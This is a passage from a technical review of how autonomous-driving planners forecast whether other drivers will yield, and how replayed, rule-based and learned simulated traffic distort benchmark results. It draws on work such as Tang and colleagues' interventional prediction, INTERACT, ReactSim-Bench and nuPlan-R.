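Two other results support Fu and colleagues' explanation. The IDM-trained agents left the road in 4.91% of scenes under replay, about as often as the replay-trained ones (5.16%), so they had not simply become worse at driving in unfamiliar traffic. The replay-trained agents also collided less often among IDM cars (4.91% against 6.50%), even though that traffic was new to them. If each group had only specialised in the traffic it knew, the IDM-trained agents should have had fewer collisions there. The difference is small and comes from three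 training runs per group, but a shortage of false alarms in training cannot easily explain it.

A fault in the simulated traffic might teach agents to drive into parked cars. Charraut and colleagues report that, by default, Waymax's IDM cars drive straight on when their recorded path ends, whatever the shape of the road. Cars that stay parked throughout a recording are already at the end of their path, so they pull away. Charraut and colleagues considered this too unrealistic to use in their own experiments. If Fu and colleagues trained with these defaults, their agents may have learned that a stationary car ahead will soon move off. Replayed parked cars stay where they are, so such an agent would drive into the back of one. That would be a real fault, but it would come from a simulator error unrelated to yielding.

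A third kind of test traffic, used in neither training run, could separate some of these explanations. Its drivers would need to brake for an obstacle when they reasonably could, which would remove most false alarms, but also sometimes compete for a gap, or the test would be as easy as one with IDM traffic. If both groups then collided about equally often, most of the difference under replay came from false alarms and the replay-trained agents' practice at avoiding them. If the IDM-trained agents still did much worse, their training had left them less able to avoid collisions. Finding out whether the parked cars were the cause would also require repeating the IDM training with parked cars that stay parked.

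The closest studies, from 2025 and 2026, leave out part of this design. Charraut and colleagues tested only among replayed cars. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation* varied the training traffic but also tested only under replay. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* warns that planners trained among IDM cars can learn to exploit them. It tests planners in eight kinds of traffic, including IDM and replay, but its own reinforcement-learning planner trained against copies of itself.

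The agents of 2023 were also weak by later standards. Fu and colleagues presented them as simple baselines that others could improve considerably, and two years later Charraut and colleagues' best agent collided in 1.74% of scenes under replay, compared with 8.67% for the replay-trained DQN. A stronger learner would not necessarily rely less on other vehicles yielding. Cutting in carries no penalty in traffic that always brakes, and if progress is rewarded, a better learner would find the cut-ins that increase its reward sooner.

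## Planners that expect others to yield

The agents trained among IDM cars learned from that traffic to rely on others yielding. A planner can make the same mistake in its own forecast. Most planners predict what nearby vehicles will do over the next few seconds and choose a path that fits the prediction. If a planner predicts that drivers will give way more often than they really do, it will cut in where it should wait, whatever traffic it meets.

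Planners make this forecast in three main ways. They can predict other vehicles without regard to their own plan, predict them separately for each plan they consider, or work out how each side would respond to the other.

### Forecasts that ignore the plan

Let x be everything the planner has observed, and sᴮ the path that the other driver will take. An independent forecast is p(sᴮ | x). In the merge example, it gives the driver behind the same chance of slowing whether the car signals early, cuts in late or stays on the ramp. In dense traffic that chance is usually small, because drivers seldom open a gap when nobody is trying to merge. Every path into the lane then appears to end in a collision, so the planner waits, and a second later the forecast is the same.

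Researchers call this the *frozen robot problem*, a name from work on robots in crowds. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) argue in *INTERACT* that a more accurate forecast would not solve it, because the forecast does not account for how others react to the plan. Isele (2019) studied merges in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* where the gaps are shorter than the car, with 4.8-metre cars and average gaps as small as 2.4 metres. A planner that looks for a large enough gap may wait there indefinitely, because one will open only if the car acts to create it.

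Independent forecasts remain common because most driving involves little negotiation. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, the strongest nuPlan planners that consider other vehicles assume those vehicles will hold their current speed and direction.

### Forecasts that depend on the plan

Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, frame the alternative as the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Their network estimates p(sᴮ | sᴬ, x), where sᴬ is the future path of the car taking action X. They trained it on 19 million recorded scenes. In each scene, they picked one vehicle and had the network predict the others, usually giving it the path that the chosen vehicle went on to take. They withheld this path in 5% of cases so that the network could also make independent forecasts. Giving the network the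 path reduced the average prediction error by 10%.

That figure describes accuracy for paths that human drivers took, while a planner mostly needs predictions for paths that nobody took. *ParkDiffusion++* (2026), a conditional predictor for car parks, includes an example in which a pedestrian yields when the car hypothetically accelerates. The paper presents this as a plausible reaction, and it may be one, but a recording cannot confirm it because the acceleration never happened.

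Conditional forecasts can also predict too little yielding. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), the predicted vehicles sometimes failed to react to the car's plan and ran into the car. The planner then rejected the plan, so this error makes the planner too cautious. Predicting too much yielding is more dangerous, because the planner then carries out the plan.

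### Why recordings overstate yielding

Human drivers don't choose at random when to go. Suppose half the drivers on a motorway are courteous and yield to 95% of the cars that go, while the other half are assertive and yield to 30%. A recording covers 200 merges, 100 with each kind of driver. The merging humans watch for a gap to start opening and go only if it does. It opens in front of 90 of the courteous drivers and 10 of the assertive ones. Among the 100 recorded "go" cases, the share of drivers who yielded is

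0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 88.5%.

A network that learns how often drivers yield when someone goes, without the opening gap as an input, will learn this figure. It is a correct description of what happens to humans. But a planner that goes without looking for the gap meets courteous and assertive drivers equally often, and the share who yield to it is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 62.5%.

With the payoffs from the merge example, going is worth an average of 1.5 points if the chance that the other driver yields is 88.5%, and −1.9 points if it is 62.5%. The threshold of 77% lies between the two, so the planner expects a gain from a manoeuvre that loses points on average.

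The difference comes from the weights in the two averages. If d is the type of driver, then

P(yield | go) = Σ P(yield | go, d) P(d | go),

P(yield | do(go)) = Σ P(yield | go, d) P(d),

where each sum runs over the types. The notation do(go), from the theory of causation, means that something outside the situation sets the action, as a planner does when it goes without reading the signs. The driver's type is a *confounder*: it affects both whether the human goes and whether the other driver yields.

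Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give a starker example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box, so in recordings of the expert, the opened box always contains the prize. An agent that learns from these recordings but cannot see where the prize is will pick a box at random and predict the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. The agent mistakenly treats its own choice as evidence of what the box contains, as if the expert had made it.

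### Reacting to a plan before it happens

A similar error can occur even when the planner sees everything relevant at the start. In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) simulated two cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The "human" car travels at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s. When both follow the simulation's rules, which combine IDM with random noise, the car due to arrive first has priority and the other prepares to stop.

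The robot car plans to accelerate hard to 10 m/s. Under the rules, it would probably do this only if the human car had happened to slow down and lose its priority. The conditional forecast therefore gives most weight to runs in which the human car slowed. In this forecast, the human car always yields and the cars never collide. Tang and colleagues then made the robot car accelerate regardless of what the human car did. The human car sometimes failed to yield, and when it did yield, it started braking much later than forecast.

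The conditional forecast is conditioned on the whole plan, so the predicted driver can react in the first second to something the robot car will do in the third. Real drivers see only what the car has done so far. Tang and colleagues propose *interventional behaviour prediction*, which estimates p(sᴮ | do(sᴬ), x) instead. For this estimate to be correct, the later part of the plan must not affect the earlier part of the forecast.

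They checked this condition in Trajectron++, a well-known prediction network, on a public dataset of urban driving. They divided a six-second plan into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. The two later parts should have contributed nothing, but each contributed about a third as much as the first. When they blocked the input responsible, the contribution fell to almost zero.

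Standard accuracy tests can give the faulty version a better score. One measure in the study was the likelihood that a model assigned to the path the other vehicle took. Compared with an independent forecast, the original network improved on this measure by 13.4% and the corrected one by only 4.8%. The recorded drivers chose their later movements partly in response to the other vehicle, so those movements contain clues about what it did earlier. A model that uses these clues scores better on recordings, but a plan invented by a planner does not contain them.

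Tang and colleagues did not measure how many crashes the error would cause on the road. They expect its effects to appear mainly in highly interactive situations, which make up a small part of driving.

### Predicting one step at a time

INTERACT, the planner that Distelzweig, Look and colleagues introduced in September 2026, avoids the timing problem. It generates five candidate four-second manoeuvres, such as an early or a late lane change. For each, it runs SMART, a neural network that predicts traffic in half-second steps. After every step, INTERACT replaces the network's prediction for its own car with the planned movement, so the other vehicles can react only to what the car has already done. Distelzweig and colleagues call this conditioning, but in Tang and colleagues' terms it is an intervention on the car's path.

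INTERACT then adjusts each manoeuvre to improve its score while leaving the forecast unchanged. A penalty keeps the adjusted path close to the original, because the predicted reactions may not apply to a different path. Without the penalty, progress rose by 4 points on a set of difficult nuPlan scenes, but the score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 because the planner had found gaps that existed only in the forecast for the original path.

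On 30 lane-change scenes, INTERACT scored 89.07 out of 100, and 4.36 points less with an independent forecast from the same network. On the difficult nuPlan scenes, where less depends on negotiation, the independent forecast scored 0.14 points higher.

The lane-change result fits the frozen robot problem, since the planner with the independent forecast made less progress and was no safer. But the other cars in these tests followed IDM and would brake for any car in front of them. In such traffic, a planner makes more progress whether it correctly anticipates when others will yield or simply assumes that they will, so the scores can't be used to tell these planners apart.

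Predicting in steps does not remove a hidden confounder either. If SMART learned from humans who went mostly in front of courteous drivers, a planned move towards the lane resembles the start of those recordings. SMART may therefore treat the move as a sign that the driver behind is courteous and predict that the driver will yield in the steps that follow. Ortega and colleagues show that a model avoids this error only if it updates its estimate of the hidden cause from the responses to its actions and never from the actions themselves.

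### Seeing what the human saw

Richer observations offer another way out. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem largely disappears if the observations already reveal the hidden cause. In the merge, the planner needs the cue that the humans used, which was the opening gap. With that cue as an input, the forecast of 88.5% applies only when the gap has opened. When it hasn't, nine drivers in ten are assertive, and the correct figure is

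0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36.5%.

The average of 88.5% and 36.5% is 62.5%, as it should be. A planner with both figures would go when the gap opens and wait otherwise, as the humans did.

Modern predictors receive some of these cues. Tolstaya and colleagues' network receives two seconds of each vehicle's speed and acceleration, and its turn signals, so it could detect a driver easing off. It would miss anything the sensors do not record. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of car horns, which human drivers hear but which are absent from camera and laser data. How much confounding remains in a well-equipped predictor is an open question, and the figures above cannot be used to estimate it because they are invented.

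Adding inputs is not always right, either. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) tested the related problem of imitating a driver, using a modified set of motorway recordings. The imitator could not see the weather, which affected both a neighbouring car's braking and the outcome for the driver. The successful method used the speed of the car in front and left out the neighbour's braking.

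Even with a perfect cue, the network couldn't learn the 36.5% from the recordings, because no human in the example went when the gap stayed closed. It has to extrapolate from the nearest cases, in which drivers mostly yielded. Tang and colleagues recommend a separate detector for plans that fall too far outside the training data.

### Choosing for both sides

A planner that chooses its own action and the other driver's response together can assume the driver will yield, even if its forecast is correct. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 10 or −10 and the second gives 6 or 4, with equal probability in each case. The second is better on average (5 versus 0), but a planner that searches for the most rewarding sequence of actions and outcomes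 will pick the first, because a reward of 10 is possible. In the merge, the most rewarding sequence is the one where the agent goes and the driver yields, so this planner would go however unlikely the driver was to yield.

Villaflor and colleagues model the car's behaviour and the world's response separately, then choose the behaviour with the best worst case. This removes the optimism, but applying it strictly to the merge would bring back the frozen robot problem, because the other driver could always refuse to yield and the penalty for waiting is never more than 0.

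Isele's planner allows the car to try as long as it can still back out. It rejects any move that would leave the car without a safe response if the other driver does not yield. It also keeps a running estimate of its chance of success with each driver, starting at 0.5 and updating by

Pₜ = αPₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)oₜ,

where oₜ is 1 if the driver is yielding at that moment and 0 if not. With α = 0.8, three observations of a driver who holds their speed would lower the estimate to 0.26, and the planner could then try another gap.

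Isele's method belongs to a family of planners that treat driving as a game. Many of them look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own. If the driver behind also wants to go first but would rather yield than crash, the merge has two obvious equilibria, one in which the agent goes first and one in which the driver does. The definition does not determine which will happen, so a planner that expects the driver to yield may meet a driver who expects the agent to yield. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) also objects that the computation grows rapidly with the number of vehicles and that human drivers are often inconsistent or not fully rational.

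Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, reduce the computation with a planner called Bayesian Iterative Best Response (BIBeR). It starts with 128 possible paths for its own car and five predicted paths for each other vehicle, and gives each path a weight. The vehicles then take turns to adjust their weights in response to one another, for ten rounds. Each adjustment is

w ← w · exp(cR),

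where R rewards progress and comfort and penalises conflict with the paths that others are likely to take. The factor c, between 0 and 1, expresses confidence that a driver is playing the game as expected. BIBeR raises c when the adjusted forecast has matched the driver's observed movement better than the original independent forecast, and lowers it when the original did better.

Suppose the original forecast gives a driver a 50% chance of yielding, and R is 2 points higher for yielding than for driving on. One round raises that chance to 88% with c = 1, but only to 55% with c = 0.1. If the rewards stayed the same, ten rounds at c = 0.1 would also reach 88%. Low confidence slows the shift towards yielding, but stops it only when c is close to zero.

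Distelzweig and colleagues explain that starting from independent forecasts gives BIBeR some freedom to choose the equilibrium that best suits its own car. The planner did worse when they started from a joint forecast, which already commits all the vehicles to one way of resolving the conflict. With a driver who will not cooperate, the same freedom could lead BIBeR to plan as if that driver will yield.

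Which planner scored higher depended on the test traffic. SPDM chooses from the same kinds of path as BIBeR but assumes that other vehicles will keep their current speed and direction. On the 30 lane-change scenes, SPDM scored 84.07 and BIBeR 81.17 among IDM cars, but among vehicles driven by SMART, BIBeR scored 70.03 and SPDM 63.40. A version of BIBeR that first discards paths using constant-speed forecasts scored 84.53 among IDM cars. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the difference to IDM cars not behaving like the humans from whom BIBeR's predictor learned. In ordinary driving, tested on a random selection of scenes with SMART traffic, SPDM scored 89.50 and BIBeR 86.50.

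### Counterparts that sometimes refuse

Replay cannot reveal the mistaken forecast in the motorway example. If the tester replays the 100 merges in which the human went, 88.5% of the recorded drivers yield, as the planner expects. In the 100 scenes where the human waited, the recorded driver carries on, so a planner that goes is likely to collide. Some of those drivers would have braked (36.5% of them, on the figures above), but the recording does not show which. The true yielding rate across all 200 scenes is 62.5%, but the tester gets 88.5% by dismissing these collisions as false alarms, or about 44% by counting them all.

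The error is even harder to detect when traffic always yields. The planner predicts that 88.5% of drivers will give way, and every driver does, so its forecast seems slightly cautious.

To expose the error, a test needs counterparts that start from the same positions and speeds but sometimes refuse to yield. If half are courteous and half assertive, 62.5% will yield to a planner that always goes, and the tester can compare this figure with the planner's forecast. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) gives a small example, in which the planner met a normal driver and an aggressive one from the same initial traffic state. It merged in front of the normal driver and gave way to the aggressive one. Isele built more varied test traffic, in which random thresholds determine when the driver behind reacts and when they yield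 as the merging car edges over. Between the two thresholds, the driver speeds up to block the gap, so some drivers compete at first and then back off.

Mustafa and colleagues compared ways of forecasting by testing five planners in 20 on-ramp merges each. All five used SMART for prediction and the same method for choosing a path. The other vehicles followed a variant of IDM, with settings that ranged from cooperative to non-cooperative.

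| How the planner forecasts other vehicles | Collisions | Average merge time |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of its plan | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Given its previous plan only | 25% | 7.8 s |
| Given each candidate plan, most likely response only | 20% | 7.5 s |
| Given each candidate plan, several responses with fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s |
| Given each candidate plan, with probabilities that change as the plan unfolds | 0% | 8.3 s |

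The planner with the independent forecast was the slowest. The three planners with simpler conditional forecasts were faster but collided more often. Mustafa and colleagues blame predictions that overestimated cooperation. In one run with a driver who would not yield, two of these three planners went ahead and crashed.

The planner in the last row can take into account that edging towards the lane will show whether the driver behind intends to yield. A plan that draws out a clear response has a lower estimated risk, so the planner tends to test how the driver responds before it commits. In left turns across oncoming traffic, it also ended in a standoff in 5% of runs, compared with 10% to 30% for the others.

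The sample is small, since a planner with a true collision rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 20 runs without a crash. The experiment also does not show whether confounded training data caused the overestimates, because all five planners used the same network and differed only in how they used its predictions.

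## Learned traffic models as counterparts

Human drivers sometimes yield and sometimes don't, so models trained on enough recorded driving might provide the mixed traffic that replay and IDM cannot.

The best of these models now imitate recorded traffic closely, but they do much worse when the tested car does something they did not predict. Testers have begun to use them in nuPlan anyway, and two studies report conflicting effects on planners' scores.

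### How the models move vehicles

SMART (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the traffic predictor used by several of the planners above, works much like a language model. Its vocabulary is a fixed set of movements, made by cutting recorded drives into half-second pieces and grouping similar ones. An entry might be 7.5 metres straight ahead, or 6 metres with a slight drift to the left. For each vehicle, the network uses the vehicle's earlier movements and the road and other vehicles within 50 metres to give every entry a probability of coming next. Training raises the probability of the movement that the recorded driver made.

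In a closed-loop test, the simulator picks a movement for each vehicle, carries it out for half a second and gives the network every vehicle's new position, including that of the planner's car. If recorded drivers tended to slow down when a car edged towards their lane, the network gives shorter movements a higher probability when the planner's car does the same. The driver behind may then slow down before the car crosses the line, whereas an IDM car would react later.

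Each movement starts where the last one ended, so small errors add up. Wu and colleagues prepared the network for this by replacing some movements in training with similar ones, which taught it to continue from slightly wrong positions.

Diffusion models generate a longer stretch of driving at once. Let x be the movements of all vehicles over the next few seconds. In training, the researchers mix x with random noise ε,

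z = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε,

and the network learns to recover x from z, the map and the vehicles' past positions. With α near 1 the movements are almost intact, and with α near 0 almost nothing but noise remains. To create new traffic, the simulator starts from pure noise and the network cleans it up, in one step or several. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MDG*, give each vehicle and each moment its own α, so that the model can keep some movements nearly fixed while it fills in the rest. Their simulator carries out the first second of the result and then runs the network again.

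A model of this kind also predicts how the tested car will move, and the other vehicles' movements fit that prediction. If the model predicts that the tested car will wait to merge but its planner merges immediately, the simulated driver behind may not react until the next update.

Learned traffic models still lack some of the information human drivers use. SMART receives each vehicle's position, heading and shape, and the diffusion model used in nuPlan also receives its speed. Neither model receives turn signals. In the merge example, signaling early would therefore have no effect on this traffic, which could respond only once the car began to move over.

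### Scoring traffic on its likeness to recordings

The best-known test of learned traffic is Waymo's Sim Agents challenge. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, state that realistic simulated drivers must be able to respond to arbitrary behaviour by the self-driving car, but the challenge does not measure this. Entrants receive one second of a recorded scene and generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Their own models drive every vehicle, including the self-driving car. The scoring software builds histograms of quantities such as speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions across the 32 versions, then uses them to estimate how likely the recorded values were. The final score is a weighted average of these likelihoods.

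SMART does much better than IDM on this measure. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) collects scores of 0.76 for SMART and 0.62 for IDM. The two scored equally on motion, and most of SMART's advantage came from staying on the road as human drivers do. On nuPlan data, SMART's vehicles were on average 0.75 metres from their recorded positions over eight seconds, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM's.

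Newer models are hard to tell apart by score, and *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) lists six between 0.7846 and 0.7865. A higher score may not mean better driving. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse notes that collisions and road departures carry half the weight in the score, and that the recordings contain false instances of both. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories included a collision, almost certainly because of labelling errors. Cornelisse then scored a driver that copied the recordings exactly, except that it never collided or left the road. It got 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

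*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between real models. A version of SMART scored 0.755, compared with 0.725 for agents that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, but the SMART version collided more often and completed fewer of its drives.

The score's treatment of time is a more serious flaw for a tester interested in reactions. Cornelisse explains that the score pools the values from all time steps. Suppose a recorded driver brakes as a car merges. A simulated driver who brakes in the same way two seconds later produces the same set of speeds in a different order, and so gets the same speed score as one who brakes on time. The delay lowers the overall score only if it changes something else, such as how close the two cars come.

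### When the tested car departs from the prediction

In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a traffic model does not control one of the cars. They ran TrafficBots V1.5, a learned model, on 4,393 scenes from Waymo's data, first with the model controlling every vehicle, then with the self-driving car following its recorded path and the model controlling the rest.

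In the first run of one scene, the model had the self-driving car pass through an intersection without slowing. In the recording, that car had stopped as the light turned yellow. When it stopped in the second run, the simulated car behind drove into it. The model had avoided a collision in the first run by controlling both cars. Stopping at a yellow light is ordinary driving, so the failure can't be blamed on a strange situation.

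Schofield and colleagues found that the traffic in the second run was clearly less realistic in 17% to 30% of scenes, depending on the threshold and on which vehicles they scored. The vehicles that had influenced the self-driving car were 68% more sensitive to the change than those the Waymo challenge evaluates. As a remedy, they propose *control dropout*, in which randomly chosen vehicles follow their recorded paths during training, so that the model trains among vehicles it does not control.

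TrafficBots scored 0.70 in the 2024 challenge, well behind SMART's 0.76. ReactSim-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, tests stronger models on a harder version of this task. To make the tested car depart from the recording, they ran a planner 16 times per scene without telling it the route. They then used rules and manual checks to select paths that put pressure on nearby drivers but left them a reasonable way to avoid a collision. The car follows the selected path whatever the traffic does. It turns in a different direction in 799 of the 2,636 scenarios, takes a shifted path in 900, and changes speed or stops in 937.

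With replayed traffic, 83.46% of scenarios contain a collision. The table shows how many vehicles per scenario, on average, were at fault for hitting the tested car.

| Traffic | Model drives every car | Tested car follows its own path |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | n/a | 0.9829 |
| CTG (diffusion) | 0.2527 | 0.6195 |
| VBD (diffusion) | 0.0819 | 0.2276 |
| MTR (motion prediction) | 0.0781 | 0.1457 |
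| SMART | 0.0125 | 0.1419 |
| CATK (SMART with further training) | 0.0095 | 0.1426 |
| TrajTok (next-token, new vocabulary) | 0.0099 | 0.1407 |

Learned traffic models do respond to the agent being tested. Vehicles driven by SMART, one such model, caused 86% fewer collisions than replayed vehicles, but about 11 times as many as when SMART drove every car.

That increase has two causes. SMART no longer controls the tested car, and that car now follows a path chosen to create conflict. Schofield and colleagues changed only the first, so their result is better evidence that taking the tested car out of the model's control causes trouble by itself. The ReactSim-Bench figures show how much trouble remains in demanding scenes, even with one of the best models.

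How closely a model imitated recordings predicted these results poorly. MTR, which was designed to predict motion rather than simulate traffic, caused six times as many collisions as SMART when each model drove every car, but almost the same number when the tested car followed its own path. MTR's vehicles still left the road more often and had more near misses. CATK imitated recordings better than SMART but reacted no better.

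One scenario closely resembles the merge example. The tested car enters the main road from a ramp earlier than it did in the recording, so the driver behind has to yield. CTG's driver carries on almost as in the recording and hits the tested car. CATK's driver brakes, but too gently to avoid a collision. TrajTok's driver slows in time.

Reactions also depend on how often the simulator reruns the model. Zhang and colleagues used two updates a second for their main results. When they varied the rate, updating more than once a second generally reduced collisions, because the traffic responded sooner to what the tested car was doing. In the cut-in example from the IDM discussion, a one-second delay nearly doubled the braking the follower needed. That was still manageable, but a tighter cut-in might not be. Very frequent updates can let errors build up, so the best rate differs between models.

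In the Waymo challenge, earlier work found that models scored better when they updated less than once every two seconds. When one model drives every car, there is no unexpected behaviour to respond to, so extra updates mainly add errors. A developer who tuned the update rate for the challenge would therefore make the traffic slower to react to a planner.

### Traffic that yields too much

ReactSim-Bench measures collisions, near misses, road departures, wrong-way driving and physically unrealistic movements. It does not measure whether a simulated driver gave way when a human would have held their place. Traffic that always made room for the tested car would score well, as long as it stayed on the road and braked at less than 6 m/s². Testing against such traffic would also fail to reveal whether the car assumes that other drivers will give way or exploits them when they do.

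The tested car's fixed path makes this worse, because now the car cannot respond to the simulated drivers. When the rude neighbours in Wang and colleagues' recordings competed for the space, the merging drivers let them through. A simulated driver who competes in the same way with a car on a fixed path may run into it, and the benchmark would count the collision as the simulated driver's fault. A model that reproduced this behaviour accurately could therefore score worse than one that always yielded.

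Learned traffic may also yield too readily, because a traffic model can learn the same mistaken lesson from recordings as the planner's forecast did in the motorway example. Its drivers would then yield too often to a planner that goes without looking, and the simulation would wrongly confirm the forecast of a planner with the same error. A collision count cannot detect this, and no experiment described here measures the size of the effect.

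Human judges might notice and mark down some excessive yielding, such as a car that stops for no reason. *ReactDrive* (November 2026), a study of a model that generates driving video, changes the tested car's path and estimates collision rates. In its human evaluation, people preferred the model's videos to those of other models for how the surrounding traffic reacted. However, a preference for one video over another does not show whether drivers yield as often as they should.

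### Planners in SMART traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues put SMART into nuPlan and compared 14 planners, including the recorded human path, under IDM and SMART. They trained SMART on 150,000 nuPlan scenes. In the tests, SMART updated the traffic every half second and always chose the most likely movement, so that repeated runs would give the same result.

On Val14, a broad set of 1,090 scenes, every planner's score fell except the simple IDM planner's, which stayed at 77. Planners trained only by imitation lost an average of 5.2 points, compared with 3.3 for hybrids of learning and rules and 2.0 for rule-based planners. CaRL, the reinforcement-learning planner of Jaeger and colleagues, fell from 93 to 90 but had the highest score.

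The pattern changed on Test14-hard, a set of 280 difficult scenes. Imitation planners lost 2.8 points there, hybrids 4.8 and rule-based planners 4.5. CaRL scored 82 under SMART, eight points ahead of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that had long led nuPlan's rankings. This lead may overstate the difference, because the set consists of the scenes where PDM-Closed had done worst.

Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are, because it leaves large gaps and yields early. In their breakdown of the scores, collisions, time to collision, progress and comfort worsened most with SMART traffic, while staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit changed little, so the other vehicles' behaviour probably caused the drop. But the breakdown cannot show that SMART's vehicles behaved more like human drivers than IDM's in these encounters. SMART's vehicles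 sometimes fail to avoid a car that departs from the recording, which may account for some of the lost points.

In lane changes, turns and other scenes with several lanes, replacing IDM traffic with SMART lowered planners' scores less than elsewhere, or raised them. The IDM planner's score rose by up to 12%. IDM cars ignore vehicles in neighbouring lanes, which can cause conflicts that a more attentive driver would avoid.

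### Two studies with opposite results

A month later, *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced IDM with a diffusion model based on an earlier one, Nexus. Most of the learned planners tested scored higher than they had with IDM, and the rule-based ones scored lower. The next table shows the planners that both studies ran on Test14-hard in comparable form.

| Planner | Hagedorn: IDM → SMART | Peng: IDM → diffusion |
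|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 69 → 64 | 68.8 → 85.9 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 → 63 | 68.8 → 75.7 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 → 58 | 60.3 → 73.4 |
| GC-PGP (imitation) | 43 → 41 | 42.8 → 46.1 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 76 → 72 | 76.1 → 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 76 → 74 | 75.2 → 67.3 |
| IDM planner (rules) | 62 → 55 | 62.3 → 57.5 |

The IDM scores agree to within 1.5 points, so the conflict almost certainly comes from the new traffic. PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in SMART traffic but loses to it by about 8 in nuPlan-R.

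Each study presents its traffic as more realistic than IDM and its ranking as fairer. Peng and colleagues attribute the learned planners' gains to better interaction skills that IDM's rigid behaviour had hidden. RasterModel, also a learned planner, does not fit this explanation, because its score fell slightly on both of their test sets.

The recorded human path cannot adapt to the traffic, so its score depends on how well the traffic fits around it. On Val14, it scores 94 among replayed vehicles, 80 among IDM cars and 76 among cars driven by SMART. A high score, like the 85.9 in nuPlan-R, suggests that the traffic stays close to the recording. A low score does not prove that the traffic is unrealistic, because a simulated driver may reasonably go first where the recorded one waited.

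The design of nuPlan-R makes this likely. Only the vehicles most involved with the tested car react, and all others replay the recording. To choose the reactive ones, Peng and colleagues give each vehicle the score

I = w₁ · exp(−d/d₀) + w₂ · |v|/v_max + w₃ · (1 − |cos Δθ|),

where d is its distance from the tested car, v its speed relative to that car, v_max the largest relative speed in the scene, and Δθ the difference in heading. The constants d₀ and w₁ to w₃ set how much each part counts. The k vehicles with the highest scores become reactive. In a merge, the driver just behind in the next lane travels in almost the same direction at almost the same speed, so only the distance term contributes much. With a small k or a low weight on distance, the most important driver in the scene could end up replaying the recording.

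Other results also point to traffic that behaves much like replay. On ordinary test scenes, four planners scored within one point of the results that Huang and colleagues list for plain replay:

| Planner | nuPlan-R, ordinary scenes | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| PlanTF | 85.0 | 85.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| PDM-Closed | 90.6 | 90.1 |

The two studies appear to use the same scenes, since their IDM results for these planners also differ by no more than two points. In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues used Diffusion Planner to drive the tested car. Its collision rate with other vehicles was 1.45% in nuPlan-R's traffic and 1.53% under replay.

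Traffic close to replay would favour learned planners. Jaeger and colleagues found that planners trained by imitation do reasonably well among replayed vehicles, which resemble their training data, but struggle to adapt to IDM traffic. Some of the learned planners' gains in nuPlan-R may therefore come from traffic that is closer to their training data. The human path's high score could have the same explanation.

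The diffusion model may also steer vehicles towards goals. When it generates traffic, it adds little noise to each vehicle's past and goal, so the generated motion should largely match both. Peng and colleagues do not specify where the goals come from. If a goal is the place the vehicle reached in the recording, it reveals part of what the driver did. If the driver yielded in the recording, the goal would be further back, and the simulated vehicle would tend to yield again whether or not the planner gave it a reason to.

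Hagedorn and colleagues always use SMART's most likely movement, which could distort results in a different way by turning probabilities into certainties. If yielding were a single choice, the merge example's 90% chance of yielding to the early merge would become 100%, and its 40% chance for the late cut-in would become zero. Such traffic would rank the two manoeuvres correctly but exaggerate the difference between them. It would also be harsher than real traffic wherever drivers sometimes yield, but less than half the time.

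Neither study tested these explanations. A direct comparison would run the same planners in plain replay and in both kinds of learned traffic. In the learned traffic, every nearby vehicle would react, no goals would come from the recording, and movements would be sampled from each model's predicted probabilities.

The reported collision rates do not show which model produces better traffic. Peng and colleagues report a 1.75% collision rate with the tested car for Nexus without their changes. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also put outside planners in the tested car and report 34.5% with a rule-based planner and 38.3% with a learned one. Different ways of counting may explain much of the gap. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) reports a failure rate for Nexus of 1.41% per vehicle but 43.12% per scene. A planner that shares a scene with dozens of vehicles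 can often meet at least one faulty driver, even if almost all of them drive well.

### Lane changes in dense traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues also tested the planners on 30 lane changes from interPlan, a benchmark that adds vehicles and obstacles to nuPlan scenes. Ten were in light traffic, ten in medium and ten in dense. The table shows some of the results, with the IDM score first.

| Planner | Light traffic | Dense traffic |
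|---|---|---|
| IDM planner (rules) | 63 → 59 | 63 → 53 |
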